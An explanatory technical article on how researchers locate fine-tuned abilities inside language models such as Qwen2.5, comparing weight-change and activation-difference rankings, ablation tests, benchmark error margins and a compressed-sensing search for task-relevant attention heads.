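# Locating fine-tuned abilities inside language models, across subjects, languages and training recipes

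## What it means to locate a fine-tuned ability

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers can then train it further, which is called fine-tuning, to make it better at mathematics, science or programming. Locating a fine-tuned ability means finding the parts of the model responsible for the improvement. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) named this problem skill localization. A developer who knew those parts could try to restore a skill that later training had damaged, or copy it into another model. The work requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so researchers mostly study small models with public weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama.

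### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, each vector has 3,584 numbers (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026, *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*) and passes through 28 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the vector. After the last layer, an output head converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores set the probabilities of the next token.

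An attention block consists of heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a "query" from the current position with "keys" from that position and the earlier ones, and uses the match to form a weighted average of their "values". Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer, or 784 in all. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this total in its search for heads that matter to a task. Each group of seven heads shares one set of keys and values. The attention block has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. The MLP block has three. Its "gate" and "up" matrices each expand the vector to 18,944 numbers. The block applies a nonlinear function to the gate's numbers and multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and a "down" matrix then reduces the result to 3,584 numbers.

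A channel is one output number of such a matrix. The matrix multiplies the incoming vector $x$, and each row of the matrix produces one output:

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

So a channel of the query matrix has 3,584 weights of its own and gives one number per token. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, count channels in all seven matrices, in the output head, and also in the embedding table and the normalization steps that rescale the vector between blocks, though these last two do not compute their outputs row by row. For Qwen2.5-7B the arithmetic comes out like this:

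| Part | Channels |
|---|---|
| Attention matrices, per layer | 8,192 |
| MLP matrices, per layer | 41,472 |
| Normalization, per layer | 7,168 |
| All 28 layers | 1,591,296 |
| Embedding table and final normalization | 7,168 |
| Output head | 152,064 |
| Whole model | 1,750,528 |

Jin and colleagues use a mask of 17,505 channels for this model, which is 1% of the total. The output head holds almost 9% of all channels.

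"Neuron" usually has a narrower meaning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts one neuron for each intermediate value in the MLP block, and each neuron is fed by one gate channel and one up channel. Qwen2.5-7B would have 530,432 neurons by this count. The unit matters whenever a paper reports a percentage, because the top 1% of Qwen2.5-7B could mean 17,505 channels, about 5,300 neurons, eight attention heads or about 76 million individual weights.

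### Training after pretraining

Writers on localization apply "fine-tuned" to models trained in very different ways. Continued pretraining keeps the next-token objective and changes the training text. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, for example, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the general Qwen2.5 base models on a mathematical corpus of more than one trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce written example answers. For Qwen2.5-Math the examples included 2 million step-by-step solutions in English and 500,000 in Chinese. In distillation a stronger model supplies the training signal, often by writing the example answers.

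Preference optimization trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates a group of answers to one question, a scorer grades each answer, and training makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same grade. Yang and colleagues ran GRPO last and used only questions that their SFT models solved in two to five of eight attempts.

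LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, limits which weights are trained, and developers can combine it with SFT or GRPO. The original matrix $W$ stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. *Aryabhata* (2025), on a model for Indian engineering entrance mathematics, reports typical settings, with adapters of rank 128 on all the attention and MLP matrices. At that rank, an adapter for a 3,584-by-3,584 matrix has about 0.9 million trainable numbers instead of 12.8 million, but the product $BA$ can still change every weight in the matrix.

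The amounts of training differ just as widely. The GRPO run on Qwen2.5-3B in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) used 7,500 questions, which is far less text than a trillion tokens. A training recipe consists of the data, objective, training length and settings, and two models with the same base and specialty can have quite different recipes.

### Three meanings of "where"

The question "where is the ability?" can mean at least three things, and researchers need a different measurement for each.

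Locating a fine-tuned ability can mean finding which weights training changed. A researcher subtracts the weights of one model from those of a related one and ranks units by the size of the change. This doesn't require running text through either model.

It can also mean: which units behave differently? Here the researcher feeds the same text to both models and records how far each channel's output differs. Jin and colleagues average the gap over the tokens of the answers:

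$$\Delta a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|a^{(1)}_{i,t} - a^{(2)}_{i,t}\right|$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the output of channel $i$ at token $t$ and the superscripts mark the two models. This activation difference depends on the text. Arabic chemistry questions and English algebra can give different rankings for the same pair of models.

A channel with two weights shows how weight change and output change can differ. With weights (1, 1) and input (2, 0), its output is 2. If training raises the second weight from 1 to 5, the weight change is large but the output is still 2, because the second input is zero. If training instead changes an earlier layer so that the input becomes (6, 0), the output rises to 6 even though the channel's weights haven't changed.

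The third meaning of "where" is the set of units the ability depends on. Neither of the earlier measurements shows whether the model needs a channel, because the channel's output can change a lot without affecting the final answer. To test this, the researcher switches units off (ablation) or copies fine-tuned weights into the original model (grafting), and then scores the model again.

Ablating units in a fine-tuned model locates what an ability uses, which may be much more than fine-tuning contributed. For example, solving a word problem requires parsing the sentence, which the base model could probably do before fine-tuning. Ablation will pick up the units for parsing along with any that training added. Isolating what fine-tuning contributed requires a comparison with the base model.

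### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary, and grafting tests whether it is sufficient. An important unit often cannot pass both tests.

When a lamp is wired in series with two switches, current has to go through both. If the lamp is lit, opening either switch turns it off, so each switch is necessary. If both switches are open, closing just one leaves the lamp dark, so neither is sufficient. When the switches are wired in parallel, current can take either path. Closing either switch then lights the lamp, and opening one leaves it lit as long as the other is closed, so each switch is sufficient but neither is necessary. Someone who tested the parallel circuit only by opening one switch at a time would conclude that neither switch did anything.

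*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes this argument with logical AND and OR gates, and both arrangements occur in transformers. A head in a late layer that works on the output of an earlier head is in series with it. Some heads act as backups when another head fails, which makes the two parallel, although the backup usually makes up only part of the loss. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds an ADDER gate, where contributions sum. An example is two lamps in one room, each on its own switch. Both tests detect both switches because each switch changes the brightness by half. Chen and colleagues prove that removal recovers AND and ADDER gates completely but can miss members of an OR gate, and that restoration recovers OR and ADDER gates but can miss members of an AND gate. Their proofs concern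 activations swapped between two inputs to a single model, but the same logic should hold for swaps between two models.

Testing units in groups helps when one unit can make up for the loss of another, just as a lamp wired to two parallel switches goes out only when both are open. But testing every group takes many tests. The 784 attention heads of Qwen2.5-7B form 306,936 pairs and even more triples.

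"Sufficient" has a weak and a strong sense in this literature. In the weak sense, units are sufficient if grafting them into a base model produces the ability while everything else in the base model keeps running. In the strong sense, which Bair and colleagues use, the selected units must produce the ability with most of the other units switched off. A set of units that passes the weak test could easily fail the strong one.

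A component can be necessary for a task without being specific to it, just as a house's main fuse is necessary for the lamp but also for the refrigerator. Bair and colleagues therefore call a head task-specific only if removing it does substantial damage to the task and little to unrelated ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, sets a stricter standard for strong evidence, requiring that restoring the units brings the behavior back, that removing them destroys it, and that the effect holds on examples not used in the search.

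### High-resource and low-resource languages

Languages are called high-resource or low-resource according to how much text they have in a model's training data, but there is no standard cutoff. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) sets it at 0.1% of the training data of PaLM, a Google model. English accounted for 78% of that data, German for 3.5%, Chinese for 0.40%, Thai for 0.04%, Telugu for 0.02% and Swahili for 0.005%. *EMMA-500* (2024) sorts the same non-English languages into three groups, with Swahili in the middle group and only Telugu in the lowest, although Telugu had four times Swahili's share of PaLM's data.

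The label also depends on the model. The language shares in PaLM's training data are a poor guide to those in Qwen2.5's, because a Chinese company developed Qwen2.5 and trained its mathematical versions on worked solutions in English and Chinese.

Text in languages with little training data is often also split into more, smaller tokens. Kannekanti and colleagues ran 1,997 professionally translated news sentences through several tokenizers. Qwen2.5's tokenizer averaged 26.6 tokens per sentence in English, 27.2 in Chinese, 51.5 in Swahili, 130.7 in Bengali and 182.4 in Telugu. An activation difference averaged over tokens therefore covers much smaller pieces of text in Telugu than in English, and some of the apparent contrast between two languages may come from that.

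### The benchmarks

Four test sets recur in this research, and their sizes limit how small a difference anyone can detect.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems in school arithmetic, each taking two to eight steps. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the model has to work out how many each person eats (six). The model must write the number itself, so guessing scores close to zero. For MGSM, the multilingual version, professional translators put the first 250 test problems into ten languages. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended it to 17 languages, including English, in *BenchMAX*, a suite of multilingual tests. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists several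 strong models at 87% to 89% on MGSM and calls the test saturated.

GPQA contains graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Each has four answer options, so random guessing would score 25%. The BenchMAX version has 448 questions per language. Its scorer extracts the model's choice from a generated reply and requires an exact match. A reply that is in the wrong format or never reaches an answer counts as wrong, so a model can score well below 25%. A rise from 12% to 20% could therefore come entirely from more replies having an answer the scorer can extract, without the model getting better at science.

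*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks for beginners, 500 of them in the test set. One task is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. The model's function passes if it satisfies three test cases. For programming tasks posed in several languages, BenchMAX uses HumanEval+, which has only 164 problems.

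| Benchmark | Test questions | Score by guessing | Value of one question | 95% margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 1,000 | near 0% | 0.1 points | ±3.1 points |
| MGSM | 250 per language | near 0% | 0.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| GPQA (BenchMAX) | 448 per language | 25% | 0.2 points | ±4.6 points |
| MBPP | 500 | near 0% | 0.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| HumanEval+ | 164 per language | near 0% | 0.6 points | ±7.7 points |

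The margins follow from the usual formula for a proportion, $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and shrink as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%; at 88% on MGSM the margin is about 4 points. When two models answer the same questions, the gap between their scores comes only from the questions that one solves and the other misses. Suppose one model solves 20 MGSM problems that the other misses, and misses 10 that the other solves. The first model leads by 4 points, and the margin on that lead is about 4.3 points. Averaging over ten languages narrows this margin less than averaging over ten independent tests would, because the ten tests are translations of the same 250 problems.

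## Ranking units by weight change and by activation difference

Qwen2.5-7B has 1,750,528 channels, too many to test one at a time, so researchers looking for a fine-tuned ability usually score every channel first and test only the highest-scoring ones. The two common scores are weight change and activation difference, which give mostly different top channels for the same pair of models.

### The procedure

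Both rankings require two models trained from the same pretrained checkpoint (a saved set of weights), so that each channel in one model can be compared with the channel with the same number in the other. Two models pretrained from different random starting weights could do the same job in differently numbered channels, so subtracting one from the other would not be informative.

To rank channels by activation difference, a researcher would:

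1. Run the same text through both models.
2. Record every channel's output at every token.
3. For each channel, take the absolute difference between the two outputs at each token and average it over a chosen set of tokens.
4. Put the channels of all layers and matrices in one list, sort it by score and keep the top p%.

The channels left at the end are the mask. Ranking by weight change needs no text. The score of channel $i$ is the length of the difference between its two rows of weights:

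$$\|\Delta w_i\| = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(w'_{ij} - w_{ij}\right)^2}$$

Jin and colleagues computed both rankings in their January 2026 study of ACT (Activation-Guided Channel-wise Ability Transfer), a method for copying abilities between models. They mainly compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the finished mathematical model, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's general-purpose assistant built on the same base. They ran both models on mathematics and science problems, with 1,500 samples for each subject in each of 11 languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Hungarian, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Vietnamese.

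The mathematics problems came from the MetaMathQA dataset, and the science problems came from MegaScience, with 500 each from physics, chemistry and biology. Jin and colleagues translated the problems with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, except for Telugu mathematics, where they used the larger GPT-4o to get better quality. They repeated the analysis on 1.5-billion-weight versions of the two models, on Qwen's programming models and, in English only, on three models fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA-2-13B.

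The ACT score is the average activation difference defined earlier, taken over the pooled answer tokens of all 1,500 samples. If a channel's outputs at three tokens are 2, 5 and 1 in one model and 3, 1 and 1 in the other, the absolute differences are 1, 4 and 0, and the score is 1.67. Pooling gives long answers more weight than short ones.

A top-1% mask contains 17,505 channels in Qwen2.5-7B, 8,861 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 25,817 in LLaMA-2-13B. Because channels differ in size, a mask with 1% of the channels does not contain exactly 1% of the weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, a query channel has 3,584 weights, a channel of the MLP "down" matrix has 18,944, and a normalization channel has one.

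### Which model to compare with

The two Qwen models share a base but were trained separately. Yang and colleagues trained the mathematical model on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics, then with SFT and GRPO, while the general model had its own instruction training. For the LLaMA-2 models, Jin and colleagues instead compared each fine-tuned model with the base.

This choice affects what the score measures. Suppose a channel's output is 1 in the base model. If mathematical training leaves it at 1 and general instruction training raises it to 6, the siblings differ by 5, and the channel ranks high even though mathematical training didn't change it. If both kinds of training raise the output to 6, the siblings don't differ, and the comparison misses a change that may matter for mathematics. Comparing with the base model would detect that change, along with everything else the model learned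 in fine-tuning, such as how to hold a conversation. Running all three models would separate these cases.

The Qwen siblings also differ in their rotary base, a setting that isn't a weight. These models represent word order by rotating queries and keys through angles that grow with position, and the rotary base controls how fast the angles grow. It is 1,000,000 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10,000 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Even with identical weights, the two models would therefore compute different attention patterns and different outputs in later channels. Activation differences include this effect, but copying weights from one model to the other would not transfer it.

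Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, used a similar ranking to study how models learn to avoid harmful answers. They applied SFT to three models with about seven billion weights each (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma), then used preference optimization to train them to be harmless. They ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations changed between the SFT model and the harmless model. Comparing other pairs of stages also gave usable rankings. They got the best results by comparing the harmless model with the model they later tried to make safer, using text that the second model had written.

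Their training method, (IA)³, only multiplies activations by learned factors and leaves the original weights unchanged, so each neuron keeps its meaning. They describe this as the basis of their approach. Jin and colleagues cannot rely on it to the same degree, because a trillion tokens of further training could change what a channel responds to, even though its index is the same in both models.

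### Which tokens to average over

ACT averages over answer tokens to capture the model solving a problem rather than reading it. The answers come from the datasets, so the text is identical for both models and their outputs line up token by token. However, the solutions may be in a style that neither model would produce.

Chen, Wang and colleagues instead had one model write a reply of up to 256 tokens, then ran both models on it. With 200 prompts, they got about 40,000 values per neuron. They included activations at the last token of the prompt and excluded those at the last token of the reply, because activations at each position determine the next token. Scoring prompt tokens instead gave less stable results, except with Gemma.

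They also used a different average, the root mean square over the set $T$ of scored tokens:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(a^{(1)}_{i,t} - a^{(2)}_{i,t}\right)^2}$$

Squaring the differences gives more weight to rare, large ones. A channel that shifts by 1 at every token and a channel that shifts by 10 at one token in ten both get an ACT score of 1, but their root mean squares are 1 and 3.2.

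In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text through a base model and its fine-tuned version and compared activations at only the first five tokens. They kept the sign of each difference, so upward and downward shifts could cancel, and recorded the vector passing through the middle layer rather than the outputs of separate matrices.

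| | ACT | Safety neurons | Activation Difference Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Jin and colleagues | Chen, Wang and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
| Main comparison | Two siblings | Two training stages | Base and fine-tuned model |
| Text | Problems with written answers | Prompts with generated replies | Unrelated text |
| Tokens | All answer tokens | Reply tokens | First five |
| Average | Mean absolute difference | Root mean square | Signed mean |

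### Distinct or translated problems

Jin and colleagues compared languages using different problems for each one, rather than translations of the same 1,500 problems, to avoid biases from shared content.

Shared content could make two languages look more alike than they are. Worked solutions are full of digits, equations and symbols, which stay the same in translation. If an English solution contains "48 / 2 = 24", so will its Arabic version, and channels that respond to this string could enter both masks. Using different problems for each language avoids the exact repetition, but any two sets of mathematics problems will still share digits and symbols.

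Using different problems for each language can also make the languages look less alike than they are. If the English set happened to contain more geometry and the Arabic set more percentages, some of the gap between their masks would come from the topics. With 1,500 problems per set, these differences should mostly average out, and a researcher could check by splitting the English problems into two halves and comparing the masks. If the two English masks overlapped by 95%, the choice of problems would explain little of a much lower overlap between English and Arabic, but it could explain a lot if they overlapped by only 50%.

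Translated copies are the closer comparison for studying how language itself affects the ranking, because they hold the mathematics fixed. Running both designs would give a better answer than either alone, but neither would remove the effects of machine translation, which tends to be worse in languages with little training data. A model's activations on Telugu text, for example, may be unusual only because the translation is clumsy.

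Earlier training on similar problems is another possible confound. MetaMathQA consists of reworked problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection of competition problems, and Yang and colleagues included problems from both training sets in the SFT data of Qwen2.5-Math. The mathematical model was therefore probably trained on close variants of the problems that Jin and colleagues used to compare it with its sibling. This overlap may account for some of the activation difference on English mathematics.

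### A few channels with very large differences

Jin and colleagues plotted the fraction of channels scoring above each possible threshold. For the 7B pair, a typical score was around 1, about 99% of channels scored below 4.5, and the largest score was about 1,000. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small fraction of the values lie very far above the rest. The same shape appeared in both subjects, in all 11 languages, at both model sizes and in the programming models.

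High scores appeared throughout the network. Jin and colleagues drew separate curves for each layer and each type of matrix, and every curve had a heavy tail. The deepest layers and the output head had slightly larger extremes, but no part of the network dominated. Each layer passes its changes on to later layers, which could explain why the extremes grow a little with depth.

In the LLaMA-2 pairs, typical differences were about 0.1 and the largest about 10. Jin and colleagues attribute these smaller differences to less training, since those models had ordinary fine-tuning on limited data rather than continued pretraining. The LLaMA-2 comparisons also used the base model as the reference, so the two cases differ in more than the amount of training.

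Since about 99% of the channels in the 7B pair score below 4.5, the cutoff for a top-1% mask must be close to 4.5. That is only a few times the typical score, so a channel just inside the mask looks much like one just outside it. A top-1% mask also exists for any two models, however similar. Comparing one of these models with a copy that has a little random noise added to its weights would still return 17,505 channels. The mask's size is therefore not evidence that the ability occupies 1% of the network.

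Chen, Wang and colleagues found a similar distribution for neurons. Of the 341,248 neurons in Llama 2, only 876 had a change score above 0.1. The distribution had a longer tail in models that did better in safety training, and they suggested that better performance may come from more neurons changing a lot.

### Why the two rankings disagree

A channel's output depends on its weights and on its input, and fine-tuning can change both. Let $w$ be the channel's row of weights and $x$ its input in one model. In the other model, let them be $w' = w + \Delta w$ and $x' = x + \Delta x$. Then

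$$w' \cdot x' - w \cdot x = \Delta w \cdot x' + w \cdot \Delta x$$

The term $\Delta w \cdot x'$ is the part of the difference that comes from retraining the row. The term $w \cdot \Delta x$ comes from the change in the input, and it can be large even if the row is the same in both models. The activation difference at a token is $|\Delta w \cdot x' + w \cdot \Delta x|$, whereas the weight change is just the length of $\Delta w$. (Query, key and value channels in Qwen2.5 also add a constant to their output, and any change in this constant adds to the difference.)

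Suppose that the input is $x = (1, 0.2)$ in one model and $x' = (1.5, 0.2)$ in the other. Three channels that read this input could behave as follows:

| Row in one model | Row in the other | Weight change | Outputs | Activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 10 and 15 | 5 |
| (0, 0.1) | (0, 1.1) | 1 | 0.02 and 0.22 | 0.2 |
| (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 3 and 3 | 0 |

The row (10, 0) is identical in both models, but its output shifted by 5 because it multiplies the part of the input that grew by 0.5. The row that went from (0, 0.1) to (0, 1.1) changed a lot, but its output shifted by only 0.2 because the changed weight multiplies an input of 0.2. The row that went from (3, 0) to (2, 0) shrank, which offset the larger input and kept its output at 3. The unchanged row therefore ranks first by activation difference and last by weight change.

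Input changes like this one can spread widely. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that whatever an early block adds to the vector running through the model stays there until a later block cancels it. A normalization step before each block also divides the vector by its length, so a large enough change in one number alters all the others. In each MLP block of Qwen2.5-7B, 37,888 gate and up channels receive the same normalized vector, so one change in an early layer could raise the scores of thousands of channels whose own weights barely changed.

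The two rankings overlap little, though more than chance would produce. For English mathematics on the 7B pair, Jin and colleagues found that 816 of the 17,505 channels in the top 1% by activation difference, or 4.66%, were also in the top 1% by weight change. Two random sets of this size would share about 175 channels, or 1%. The overlap varies with the language and the training recipe.

Part of the disagreement may come from the weight score. It is the Euclidean length of a row's weight change, so it grows with the number of weights in the row. If training moved every weight by the same amount, a down channel with 18,944 weights would score 2.3 times as high as a query channel with 3,584, and a normalization channel with one weight would score one-sixtieth as high as the query channel. Dividing the score by the square root of the number of weights would correct for this. Weight changes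 in the 7B pair also had a heavy tail, but Jin and colleagues found it less extreme than the tail of the activation differences.

Jin and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that activation differences find weights that are important to the ability but that fine-tuning may not have trained well. A simpler explanation, consistent with the arithmetic above, is that many of these channels only pass on changes from earlier layers. Which explanation is right matters for ability transfer, because if a channel's row is the same in both models, copying it does nothing, no matter how large its activation difference is.

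A researcher could measure how much of each channel's difference comes from its input by also calculating $w \cdot x'$, the output of the old row on the new input. The part due to the input is $w \cdot x' - w \cdot x$, and the part due to the change in the row is $w' \cdot x' - w \cdot x'$. For the row (10, 0), the old row already gives 15 on the new input, so the entire difference of 5 comes from the input. Ranking channels only by the part due to the change in the row would combine the advantages of both scores, because the ranking would depend on the text but an unchanged row would always score zero.

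### Gains and losses look the same

The ACT score is an absolute value, so swapping the two models doesn't change any score. But which model is better depends on the subject. The mathematical model scored higher than the general one on English mathematics (92.4% against 82.0%) and lower on Arabic science (14.3% against 26.6%). The procedure for making a mask is the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the masks could not tell which one came from the task where the mathematical model was ahead.

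The Arabic science score is also well below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that many of the model's replies contained no answer the scorer could extract. Some channels in that mask may have more to do with the form of the reply than with science.

Even within one task, a channel whose change helps and a channel whose change hurts can get the same ACT score. Averaging absolute values also hides whether a channel's output rose or fell. A channel scores 5 if its output rises by 5 at every token, but also if it rises by 5 at half the tokens and falls by 5 at the rest. The steady rise could be a constant offset unrelated to the problem being solved, whereas the mixed pattern must depend on the text. The signed average that Minder and colleagues use is 5 for the steady channel and 0 for the mixed one, so reporting it next to the ACT score would distinguish them.

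The safety study illustrates how much the direction can matter. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one version of each model to be harmless and another to be helpful. About 15,000 neurons ranked high for both. In Llama 2, replacing these neurons' values in the harmless version with those from the helpful version raised the helpfulness score by 9.3 points, but also raised the harm score by 9.7. Putting the harmless version's values into the helpful version lowered both scores. Both kinds of training rely on these neurons but require different values, so a large overlap between two masks does not mean that the two abilities are compatible.

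### Large outputs raise the score

ACT compares raw differences, and some channels have much larger outputs than others. A channel that usually outputs about 1,000 and shifts by 1% scores 10, while one that usually outputs about 1 and quadruples scores only 3. Only the first would make the top 1% on the 7B pair.

Activations can differ greatly in scale, even within one vector. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through 27 models and recorded their largest activations. The largest value in Qwen2.5-7B was 13,248, in a vector whose median absolute value was 5. Sun and colleagues traced such spikes in the same model to the MLP blocks of the fourth and fifth layers, which add them at a few positions in the vector. The last two layers cancel them.

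The spikes occur at only a few tokens, so their effect on an ACT score depends on where those tokens are. If a value of 13,000 shifts by 10% at one answer token in 200, that token alone adds 6.5 to the channel's average, which is enough to put the channel in the mask. A spike on a question token adds nothing, because ACT leaves the question out.

Differences in scale alone could produce the heavy tail. If fine-tuning changed every channel's output by exactly 10%, no channel would be special, but the differences would be distributed like the outputs, with a few channels far above the rest. A heavy tail is therefore weak evidence that an ability sits in a few channels. Dividing each channel's score by its usual output size would test whether scale explains the tail, but the divisor would need a minimum value so that tiny shifts in channels that are almost always inactive don't get huge scores.

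The output head also has a scale problem. Each of its channels gives the score of one token in the vocabulary, and only the gaps between these scores affect the probabilities. If one model scored every token 5 points higher than the other did, the two would assign the same probabilities, but all 152,064 output-head channels would have an activation difference of 5. That is several times as many channels as the top-1% mask can hold. Subtracting the average token score from each model's outputs before comparing them would remove this shift. Jin and colleagues note that the output head takes up a larger part of the masks in the LLaMA-2 models, and suggest this is one reason the masks for different subjects resemble each other in those models.

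### A difference is not yet a cause

A channel can behave differently on mathematics problems without helping to solve them. It might respond to the model's usual answer format, or behave differently on every kind of text.

Minder and colleagues found differences of this general kind in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including one trained on false claims about baking cakes and another trained to give risky financial advice. The words most closely associated with the average activation differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even when the models were processing unrelated text. Adding the differences to a model's activations while it generated text made its output similar to its fine-tuning data. A language-model agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

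If a model trained on mathematics has a constant shift like this on all text, the shifted channels will score high on mathematics problems, but just as high on a cooking recipe. A control would be to compute the same scores on neutral text and look for channels that shift more on mathematics. Jin and colleagues compared subjects and languages with one another, but all their inputs were reasoning problems in mathematics, science or code.

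The comparison with Qwen2.5-Math is limited because Minder and colleagues studied models trained on narrow, repetitive data, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into that data removed most of the effect. Training on a trillion tokens of varied mathematics may produce a weaker effect. In the same study, removing the constant shift made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, so the shift isn't just a side effect.

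*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes multiplying the activation difference at a given layer by a matrix that approximates how a shift there would change the model's final vector. A small difference that later layers amplify can then score higher than a large one that has little effect on the final vector. The score is still an estimate, because the matrix comes from the base model and treats the later layers as if they were linear.

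The change may also not correspond to single channels or neurons. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compared a base model with a version trained for reasoning, using a language model to judge what each MLP neuron responds to. The judge classed about 3% of neurons in both models as specific to reasoning, so the training seemed to have changed little. When the researchers trained a separate set of features to capture the change, the judge classed about 8% of those features as specific to reasoning. Such a feature can combine small changes in many neurons, none of which would rank high alone. The paper calls the judge's classifications an imperfect proxy.

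The direct way to check a ranking is to intervene on the units it selects and see whether the model's behavior changes. Chen, Wang and colleagues ran the SFT model while replacing the values of the top 20,000 neurons with values from the harmless model. This recovered more than 90% of the improvement in safety, while replacing 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. They also tried groups of 20,000 from lower and lower in the ranking, and the benefit fell off quickly, so a high score did predict a neuron's influence. They caution that they trained with (IA)³ and don't know how training all the weights, as developers often do, would affect these neurons.

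## Switching units off to see whether the ability fails

To test whether a model needs the top-ranked units, researchers can ablate them, usually by setting their outputs to zero. But damage to almost any part of a network can lower a score, so a drop in accuracy means little without a comparison.

### What to compare the drop with

Switching off the same number of random units shows how much of the drop comes from damage in general. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also match the random units by type, so they would compare three MLP blocks and ten heads with a random three and ten. They define the necessity of a set of units as

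$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random units} - \text{accuracy without selected units}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Bair and colleagues report results for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. The intact model solves 78.5% of GSM8K problems. It solves about 72.5% with five random heads switched off and 37.9% with the five heads that ranked highest for mathematics switched off. The necessity of those five heads is therefore (72.5 − 37.9) / 78.5, or 0.44.

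The other comparison is with unrelated tasks, because heads that every task needs also pass the random-unit test.

### Finding heads with a hundred tests

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Switching them off one at a time takes 1,024 tests. A greedy search, which removes the most damaging head and then tries all the others again, takes about 5,120 tests to choose five. Bair and colleagues instead switch off many heads at once and work out afterwards which ones were responsible. They borrow the idea from compressed sensing, a set of techniques for reconstructing a long list of numbers from a few measurements when nearly all the numbers are zero. Their procedure is:

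1. Take 100 questions from the benchmark.
2. Draw random sets of heads, balanced so that every head appears in about the same number of sets. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, they drew 100 sets of about 20 heads, so each head appeared about twice.
3. Switch off one set at a time and record the model's accuracy.
4. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from which heads were off.
5. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients, switch them off together and score the model on the full benchmark.

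The regression is a Lasso, which looks for an explanation that involves few heads:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\left\|y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\right\|_2^2 + \lambda \|x\|_1$$

Here $M$ is the number of tests and $y$ lists their accuracies. $\Phi$ is a table with a 1 wherever a test switched a head off and a 0 elsewhere. $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on, and $x_j$ is the change in accuracy from switching off head $j$. The first term penalizes poor predictions. The second penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in $x$, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

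A model with six heads, A to F, and an intact accuracy of 80% shows how four tests can be enough:

| Test | Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 70% |
| 2 | A, D, E | 40% |
| 3 | B, D, F | 50% |
| 4 | C, E, F | 80% |

The score did not drop in test 4, so the simplest assumption is that C, E and F have no effect. In that case, switching off A and B together lowers the score by 10 points (test 1), A and D by 40 (test 2), and B and D by 30 (test 3). The only solution is that A accounts for 10 points, B for none and D for 30.

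Without the penalty, other answers would fit equally well. For example, A, B and E could each cost 5 points, D could cost 30, and removing F could add 5. This also reproduces all four accuracies, but the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 50 instead of 40. With a small $\lambda$ and $\beta_0$ fixed at 80%, the Lasso picks the solution with A and D. (Bair and colleagues let the regression estimate $\beta_0$ too.)

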